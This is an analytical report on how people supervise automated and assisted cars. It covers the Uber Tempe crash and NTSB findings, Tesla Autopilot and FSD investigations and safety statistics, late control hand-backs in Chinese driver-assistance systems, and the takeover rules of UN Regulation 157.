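The NTSB gives 3.5 seconds for the first row and 1.9 for the second. Subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact gives close to the same figures. That subtracts too much, because without braking the car would cover its stopping distance in about 1.1 seconds. The NTSB's overall estimate that an attentive operator had 2 to 4 seconds to respond holds either way.

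A driver who braked 1.5 seconds after reaching the straight, Green's typical response time for a surprise in daylight, would have stopped in time. Darkness and supervising could each have slowed the response. In the simulated British town, drivers responded up to about a second later with driver assistance than when driving manually. A response time of 2.5 seconds would have left almost no margin with full braking, and none with weaker braking.

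However, the car did not have to stop to miss Herzberg. The damage was slightly to the right of the car's centre, so she was already more than halfway across its front, and modest braking would have given her more time to get clear. The NTSB was therefore right to conclude that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that some normal drivers would still have hit her, which is compatible with the NTSB's "probably".

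Once Vasquez looked up, she responded about as fast as people usually do. She began steering roughly a second later, 0.02 seconds before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. Even with faster reflexes, she could not have stopped the car in the 19 metres that remained when she looked up.

### The operator's job

Vasquez was on her second lap of an 18-kilometre loop that she had driven about 70 times before with the automation on. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, to hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and to record unusual events on a tablet. In 39 minutes on public roads that night, the system handed control back to her once. She took control 3 seconds after the alert and switched the automation on again about 10 seconds later. It then ran for the remaining 19 minutes without handing back control.

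Until the autumn of 2017, two people had shared this work. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes the person in the driver's seat calling out cyclists, pedestrians and signs while a colleague checked on a laptop that the software had detected them. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that the tablet had made it easier to record events and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denies that cost was a factor. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

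The second person had been another pair of eyes and somebody to talk to. Operators told Wired that phones became harder to resist once they were alone. Adam Caplinger, who worked for Uber in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. The car's video showed that he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing, and Uber fired him.

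Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 people breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, had emailed executives and lawyers to warn about poorly trained operators and frequent damage to cars. He urged the company to put a second operator back in each car.

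### Why people stop noticing

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The classic experiment is Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948 after wartime concern about radar operators who missed signals. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

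Automated driving produces a similar decline. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect.

This effect explains only part of what happened in Tempe, because people in vigilance experiments are trying to watch. Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. It came only about a quarter of an hour after she reached public roads, on the same stretch where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

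The NTSB's explanation is automation complacency, which means people check a system too little because it rarely fails. The more reliable the system, the less likely its supervisor is to catch a failure. Complacency can build over many trips, so starting a new shift does not necessarily remove it. Green cites a 2017 study by Large and colleagues in which supervisors spent more and more time on other tasks as they came to trust the automation. The Volvo experiments suggest that complacency can also set in within half an hour.

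### The NTSB's findings and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

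Prosecutors first considered whether Uber was criminally liable. The county attorney in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

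Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (Newsday, 2023).

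What Vasquez was looking at remained in dispute. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at the time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account played a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a second phone on her knee.

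### Was the operator responsible?

Tiffany Brady, who prosecuted the case, told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Much supports this view. Vasquez was a trained employee, unlike a car owner who has misunderstood an advertisement. Her training covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and she knew that the software was experimental and that Uber banned phones. The police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). Losing concentration after an hour of monotony is involuntary, but starting a television show just before driving onto public roads is a choice that puts strangers at risk. If the defence's account is right, Vasquez still chose to read messages while the car was moving, though that is less damning.

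Green replies that the important question is why Vasquez felt comfortable looking away at all. She had learned from some 70 uneventful loops that the car would manage, and he considers it nonsense to expect anyone to watch the same road with full attention for that long. He argues that she had a few seconds to prevent the death, whereas Uber had months, knew that operators were using phones and removed the second person anyway. He finds it astonishing that the NTSB explained how predictable her inattention was and then named it as the probable cause. He suspects that investigators call the last event before a crash its cause and everything earlier a contributing factor. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, similarly argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber left her alone in the car.

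Green's argument is weaker where he faults the car for not giving Vasquez a timely takeover request, as a car with conditional automation should. Under Uber's procedures, operators had to look for hazards themselves, so she had no reason to count on a warning. Perfect attention is difficult, but that does not excuse every kind of inattention. An operator whose mind wandered for a moment would have a much better defence than one who looked down for a third of the trip.

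His objection is more convincing as a criticism of Uber's plan than as a defence of Vasquez. A court can hold her responsible for using a phone even though Uber should have expected some operator to do so. But punishing only her risks making the operator a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a wider failure. The plan most needed an alert operator when the software failed to recognise a hazard, yet Uber could not tell during a drive whether the operator was watching.

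Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a short loop in Pittsburgh with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). Each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and it had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

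## Driver assistance on public roads: Tesla in the United States and late hand-backs in China

Rafaela Vasquez was a trained employee supervising a prototype, but millions of car owners now supervise driver assistance on ordinary journeys, usually with no training. Their crashes often follow one of two patterns. In some, the hazard was in view for many seconds and the driver did nothing. In others, the car gave up control or sounded a warning so late that a driver relying on it could not avoid the crash. The best evidence on hazards in plain view comes from Teslas in the United States, and much of the evidence on late hand-backs comes from China.

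Tesla has offered two such systems. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets but is only driver assistance, despite its name.

### Hazards in plain view

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit more slowly. In 145, the car lost traction, for instance on a wet road, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least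 13 of the crashes were fatal.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these results:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

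In more than half of these crashes, then, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, but few used that time. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all, and 78 per cent steered equally late or not at all. In one crash in March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina struck a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver.

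Five seconds is enough for an attentive driver but leaves little margin. At 120 km/h, the driver has 2.9 seconds before hard braking must start, and a stationary car does not loom noticeably until about 4.2 seconds before impact, even by the lower of the two thresholds given earlier. The flashing lights of an emergency vehicle would reveal the danger sooner, and the investigation began with crashes into such vehicles. The 19 crashes with ten seconds or more are therefore the clearest evidence of inattention. Some drivers in the five-second cases may have been watching and waiting for the car to brake, as people did on Volvo's test track.

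The investigation covered only crashes, and nobody counted the times when a driver looked up and braked in time, so it shows how supervision fails but not how often.

The 111 accidental switch-offs involved a different misunderstanding. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering stopped but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail. In 43, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

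### What the car checks about its driver

Production cars mainly monitor drivers with either a steering sensor that detects the slight force of a hand on the wheel or a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. The hand sensor is a weak test of attention because someone can hold the wheel while reading a phone, which a camera would at least detect.

The drivers in the frontal crashes NHTSA examined had met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' driver assistance and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for pairing weak monitoring with a system that did much of the driving. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and switched its own steering off if they persisted. Other makers' systems let the driver steer briefly and then resumed automatically. Having to restart the system after every small correction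 gives drivers a reason not to make them. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors used words such as "assist".

### The recall and the doubts about it

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 that covered 2.03 million cars and consisted of a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

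- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, in which case an accidental steering override also switches off the cruise control and the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has shut out three or five times, depending on whether the cabin camera is available
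- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the remedy worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, including crashes of all three earlier types. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

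Twenty crashes in about four months is a slower pace than the 216 of the same types that NHTSA had counted in the year to August 2023, but the 20 was a preliminary count. It also could not be converted into a crash rate, because the agency was still asking Tesla how far the updated cars had driven. Poor uptake cannot explain any remaining problem, because Tesla had updated about 99 per cent of the cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

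### Blinded cameras and late alerts

NHTSA's newer inquiries concern FSD. One, opened in 2024, examines how FSD performs when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. Another, opened in October 2025, examines traffic violations such as running red lights and covers about 2.88 million cars (NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025)).

FSD includes software meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one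 step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall.

NHTSA was still collecting evidence in July, when it sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how many seconds pass between something first obscuring the view, FSD recognising the problem and the driver getting an alert. It added that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was not working well, or that they had to act. Noticing such a problem is harder than watching for obstacles, because a driver can see a stopped lorry but cannot directly see what a camera is missing.

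### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran past a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. His foot had been on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control, and the company said no car of the time would have prevented the crash. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has since settled a case over a woman killed in 2023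 by a car using FSD, according to the European Transport Safety Council in Brussels.

This is an unusual example of supervision because McGee's foot was on the accelerator, so the car could not have slowed down by itself even if it had detected the danger. The jury still did not accept the driver's mistake as a complete explanation.

### Ford's hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. Early in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it ran into stationary cars at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. NHTSA found in January 2025 that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects first detected when the car was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid braking for false alarms.

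Above that speed, the driver was the only protection against a car stopped in the lane. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a driver can first notice the image of a stationary car growing about 4.4 seconds before impact, again using the lower threshold, and must brake hard by 2.0 seconds before impact to stop in time. That leaves 2.4 seconds for someone whose hands are off the wheel and who may expect the car to brake. Tesla's monitoring was unusually weak, but stronger monitoring would not remove this problem.

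The NTSB issued a finding on BlueCruise on 31 March 2026. Several European countries already allow BlueCruise. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to examine how the system performs there.

### Is a driver with FSD safer than a driver alone?

Tesla's case for FSD is that the car and an attentive driver catch each other's mistakes. Its figures from February 2026, which Internet Info Agency (2026) reported, give the average distance between serious collisions:

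| | Miles per serious collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 0.86 million |
| US average | 0.66 million |

The FSD figure comes from 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, random variation could change the figure by only about 7 per cent either way, and the doubts are about what Tesla compares it with.

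The comparison with the US average is the least reliable. Tesla counted its own crashes only if they set off an airbag, but took the national rate from a category that includes much milder crashes. heise online's *Tesla FSD* reports that counting only airbag crashes on both sides reduces an advertised advantage from ten to one to about three to one. Even that ratio overstates FSD's advantage, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car 12.8, and newer cars of any make have better safety equipment. Carrier Management (2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing. Tesla has nonetheless told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives. The Miami Herald points out that this figure assumes an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the United States, including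 lorries and motorcycles.

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is much fairer, since the cars and their safety features are similar. On the February figures, FSD had 59 per cent fewer serious collisions per mile. In *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European regulators, the reduction ranges from 40 to 69 per cent depending on the type of road. Separating road types matters because motorway miles are safer than city miles. The comparison is still not fully fair, because drivers can switch FSD off in snow or at an awkward junction and drive the riskiest miles themselves.

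Crashes that follow a takeover are also difficult to count. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, as two US senators noted in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Five seconds is short compared with the roughly eight seconds that drivers in Gruden's simulator needed for their steering to settle. In the detailed Autopilot cases, 12 of the 55 crashes after an accidental switch-off were not among those that happened within five seconds. Tesla may also miss severe crashes that destroy the car's transmitter, though this affects manual driving too.

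In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a safety researcher, dismisses Tesla's November 2025 report as "marketing puffery". That criticism fits the national comparison better than the comparison between Teslas, which is real but incomplete evidence that FSD, as people use it, is associated with fewer serious crashes. The figures cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the driver, because the miles count in FSD's favour even when a person grabs the wheel and prevents a crash. They therefore do not support weaker supervision, and they do not isolate what happens when the driver stops paying attention.

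### The European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 under a procedure for technology that existing EU rules do not cover, which Ford also used for BlueCruise. Nearly a dozen countries have followed. Member states are due to vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. Tesla needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and a rejection would also cancel the national approvals, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

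France, which had long been sceptical, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla had tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It had also changed a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit, lowering the maximum excess from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before approval.

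RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it ran its own tests and checked how Tesla collected its data. ETSC replies that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars is meant to answer this objection, since those cars had active safety features switched on. European experience is still limited. The customer data come from about 70,000 users in five countries between April and August 2026, according to EVWire.

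### Control returned at the last moment

On the day of the French announcement, Tesla also began releasing the software to some cars in China. Several Chinese manufacturers already sell driver assistance that follows a route, changes lanes and takes exits by itself, often under the name Navigate on Autopilot (NOA).

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 with three students on board was using such a system at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province. It was late evening, and roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. The car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h. All three students died.

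The driver responded quickly, in well under the average time in Zhang's collection of experiments. To stop from 116 km/h, a driver must brake hard at least 2.0 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver who responded after one second could have stopped with full braking if the warning came four seconds before impact, but nobody could have stopped if it came only two seconds before. The recorded pedal position never passed 38 per cent, which is the kind of partial braking that Green warns about.

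In a more recent case, the driver had even less warning. Huang (2026), in *碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a driver using NOA at 120 km/h on the Shanghai–Kunming expressway. The system switched itself off when the car was about 10 metres behind a lorry, leaving the driver in control, and the car ran into the back of the lorry.

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.3 seconds. The lorry was probably moving, which would have given the driver slightly more time to react. If it was travelling at 80 km/h, the time to collision was 0.9 seconds, still too short for a surprised driver to look up, understand the situation and brake.

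A driver who was watching, however, could have braked before the hand-back. Chinese traffic regulations require a gap of at least 100 metres at speeds above 100 km/h. Closing from 100 metres to 10 would have taken about 8 seconds behind a lorry doing 80 km/h, or 2.7 seconds behind a stationary one. The hand-back came too late for anyone who depended on the system to brake. Under the rules of driver assistance, drivers are not supposed to depend on it, but they learn to wait for it to brake when it normally does so for lorries.

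Some Chinese car owners suspect that manufacturers design the systems to switch off before a crash so that the record shows a human in control. Huang reports this suspicion but gives no evidence for it. A rule like NHTSA's, which covers any crash within 30 seconds of the system's use, would make such a design pointless for crash reporting.

Huang also reports simulator tests by a team under Zhu Xichan, a former professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. On average, the system's alert came 1.7 seconds before the crash, but drivers needed 2.3 seconds to recognise it and take over effectively. The actual shortfall is larger than 0.6 seconds because the driver still has to brake after taking over. At 120 km/h, the average driver would need about 4.4 seconds in total, including 2.1 for hard braking.

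### Half a second before leaving the lane

Tests of real cars support the same conclusion. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two cars with driver assistance into bends on a closed track in Chengdu. The times in the table run from the car's warning to the moment the car left its lane. The sideways acceleration (speed squared divided by the bend's radius) shows how demanding each bend was.

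| Bend radius | Speed | Sideways acceleration | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 60 km/h | 1.1 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m | 90 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m | 110 km/h | 1.9 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m | 120 km/h | 2.2 m/s² | Left lane, 0.48 s | Stayed in lane |
| 250 m | 90 km/h | 2.5 m/s² | Left lane, 0.79 s | Stayed in lane |
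| 250 m | 120 km/h | 4.4 m/s² | Left lane, 0.42 s | Left lane, 0.47 s |

The warnings in car A lasted 0.56 seconds on average, and the only warning in car B lasted 0.47 seconds. Lane keeping also switched off as soon as the warning sounded, so the driver had to respond without its help.

These failures look predictable, because Car A handled every bend up to 1.9 m/s² and failed in every one from 2.2 m/s² upwards. A car could use its speed and a map to predict such a failure several seconds before the bend and slow down. It could not predict a lorry that has just broken down in the same way.

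In other tests the researchers drove the cars towards obstacles, mostly at 60 km/h. Neither car recognised or warned of an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. The test drivers, who expected the obstacles, swerved in time.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds of warning for an obstacle and 1.87 seconds for a lane departure, but neither figure is a safe minimum. Both include 1.40 seconds, the average time left when the test drivers stepped in, which reflects how long they were told to wait. For obstacles, Li and colleagues added Zhang's average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which many drivers exceed. For lane departures, they added the 0.47 seconds that car B happened to give, which does not measure how much time a driver needs.

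The researchers also describe two real crashes from 2022 in which the car gave no warning. In one, a car using NOA took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. NOA stopped steering 2.4 seconds before impact and switched off completely 0.65 seconds later. The driver braked and steered with 0.75 seconds left and hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. In the other, on a straight, well-lit road, the car drove towards a construction vehicle that had its tail lights on. Ten seconds before the crash the car was 250 metres away, but the driver took over only in the last 1.5 seconds. That crash fits both patterns, since the car gave no warning and the driver had plenty of time to react without one.

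### What Chinese rules require

Li Xiang, head of the carmaker Li Auto, has said that an instant hand-back of control to the driver fully complies with the regulations, even though it is the most dangerous moment for a human. The driver remains legally responsible. Li also says that nearly half of all crashes involving driver assistance happen at takeover, but Huang, who quotes him, gives no data to support the figure.

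China's industry ministry proposed stricter requirements after the Xiaomi crash. Its draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, published in September 2025, would require manufacturers to equip new models from 2027 to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This monitoring should mean that fewer drivers are looking away when a hazard appears, but it does not make late warnings come earlier.

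Some car owners want to ban the system from switching off until the driver has demonstrably taken over, or else to have the car stop automatically at the roadside. Others have called for ten seconds of warning, which Zhu considers difficult at motorway speeds because the car would have to identify an obstacle 300 to 400 metres away. An engineer at a carmaker told Huang that only expensive laser sensors can detect objects at 300 metres, and that their range falls to about 150 metres in darkness or very bad weather. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 150 metres in 4.5 seconds.

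## The ten-second warning: UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 already includes the ten seconds of warning that some Chinese drivers want, but it applies only to conditional automation. It was the first international rule for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to its United Nations treaty record. At first it covered speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to *UN R157*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

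The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls the technology an automated lane keeping system. Drivers can use it only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

### Checking that the driver is available

While the car drives itself, it must keep checking that the driver could take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also check for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. If it has not detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

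These checks allow reading or watching a film but not sleeping. However, if a driver dozes off just after passing the check, the permitted delays are 30 seconds before the first warning, 15 more before the request and at least 10 more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. A good eye camera should detect sleep much sooner, and the car still monitors the road in the meantime.

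### From the request to a standstill

The table shows what happens if the driver never responds and the car stays at 130 km/h until it begins to stop.

| Time after request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops films or games on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Adds a vibration or brief tug of the brakes, if it has not already, and makes the warning stronger | 144 m |
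| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes steadily at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car must normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², about half the deceleration of hard braking. It should stop in the safest place it can reach. Any system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach that place, but the car may stop in its own lane if it can't reach the hard shoulder. Once stopped, it stays there with its hazard lights on until the driver moves it.

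The timing of the request depends on the problem. For a limit known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must ask early enough to stop before reaching it even if nobody responds. In the example above, that means asking at least 524 metres before the limit. The car must ask as soon as it detects an unplanned event such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once.

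The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the warning starts before it begins to stop. This does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' warning of every hazard.

### What counts as taking over

If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down and issues a takeover request, but the system stays on. Drivers therefore cannot take over by only touching the brake, as some did in Gruden's earlier experiment.

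Drivers can switch the system off by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. They can also use the off switch, provided they have control of the steering. Once the car has asked the driver to take over, taking hold of the wheel also switches the system off if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. To count as attentive, the driver must be looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or making head movements directed mainly towards driving.

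After the handover, no other system may automatically continue steering the car or controlling its speed. Regulation 157 allows some steering support that fades out gradually, and emergency braking must stay available. By contrast, in the accidental switch-offs that NHTSA investigated, Tesla's cruise control stayed on after the automatic steering stopped.

A driver who looks up, grabs the wheel and glances at the road could meet the test for taking over within two or three seconds. By then, people watching the Delft videos knew which lanes the other cars were in, but not much about their speeds. The rule requires the car to wait ten seconds for a slow driver, but it doesn't require a hasty driver to use that time to understand the traffic. It also stops films only on the car's own screens, so a driver can keep holding a phone, which Zhang's team found to be one of the main causes of slow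 takeovers.

### Where the ten seconds came from

Neither the main text of the regulation nor its annex on model drivers gives a reason for choosing ten seconds. Ten seconds may simply be a round number that the negotiators could agree on. The drafting papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* include a consolidated draft that Germany submitted in January 2019 and a version from a day later with changes from the parts suppliers' association CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA.

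The ten-second warning is fairly consistent with experiments on how quickly people take the wheel. In the hypothetical group of drivers used earlier, with a mean takeover time of 3 seconds, about one in 370 would need more than ten seconds. If the mean and the spread were a third larger, about one in 70 would. For these drivers, the car would stop with its hazard lights on, which has its own dangers on a motorway but is far better than having nobody in control.

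Ten seconds leaves less margin for understanding the traffic and settling down to drive. A driver who looks up one second after the alarm has nine seconds left, and people in Delft were still getting better at judging speed after 12. On Gruden's figures, drivers need about 11 seconds to take over and steady the steering. The rule allows carmakers to wait longer than ten seconds, so they could use an adaptive time budget as long as it never fell below that minimum.

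### Why the car has to handle sudden hazards alone

A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect things at least 150 metres ahead, less than half the 361 metres it covers in ten seconds at that speed. The original version of the regulation, for traffic jams, had a similar mismatch. It required a detection range of 46 metres at 60 km/h, though a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds at that speed.

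If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects a stationary lorry at 150 metres, impact is 4.2 seconds away. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 81 metres from this speed, so the driver would have 1.9 seconds to look up, understand the danger and start braking. A driver who took 2.7 seconds, close to the average in experiments, would hit the lorry at about 78 km/h.

The regulation therefore requires the car itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, and to slow down if rain or fog reduces its sensors' range. The required sensor ranges assume braking at 5 m/s². From 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes 130 metres of the required 150, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for the car to react.

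If braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering away if that is at least as safe. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore a driver's steering that would cause an imminent collision. The system must not switch itself off because a situation is too difficult. The Chinese car that switched off its assistance 10 metres behind a lorry would have broken this rule if it had been operating under Regulation 157.

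The regulation requires the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing in clear view only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car has to try to reduce the risk. Pedestrians are not allowed on these roads, but people do get out of broken-down cars, and the person behind the wheel of the automated car may be watching a film.

### The model of a careful driver

The regulation also sets a general standard for which collisions a car should be able to avoid: those that a "competent and careful human driver" could avoid. An annex defines this driver in numbers.

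In the annex's first model, the driver starts judging the risk when the centre of a vehicle in the next lane has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane, since vehicles normally wander about that much. The judgement takes 0.4 seconds, and a vehicle cutting in counts as a danger if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver starts to brake. The driver only brakes and never steers, and braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

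The total delay before braking is 1.15 seconds, slightly shorter than Green's 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal. A real driver would first have to notice the sideways movement, so the model represents a driver who is already looking in the right place.

A second model also takes 0.75 seconds to react but starts braking gently when the gap first becomes uncomfortable. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² at that stage and up to 6 m/s² if the danger becomes critical. Both models are guidance, but the main text sets its own requirement for certain vehicles that cut in.

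### A lorry pulls out

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 130 km/h and a lorry doing 80 km/h moves into its lane. The difference is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The regulation measures the time to collision when the lorry's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the car must avoid a crash if

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second is a delay before the brakes act. Here they come to 1.16 and 0.35 seconds, so the car must avoid the lorry whenever the gap at that moment is more than 21 metres.

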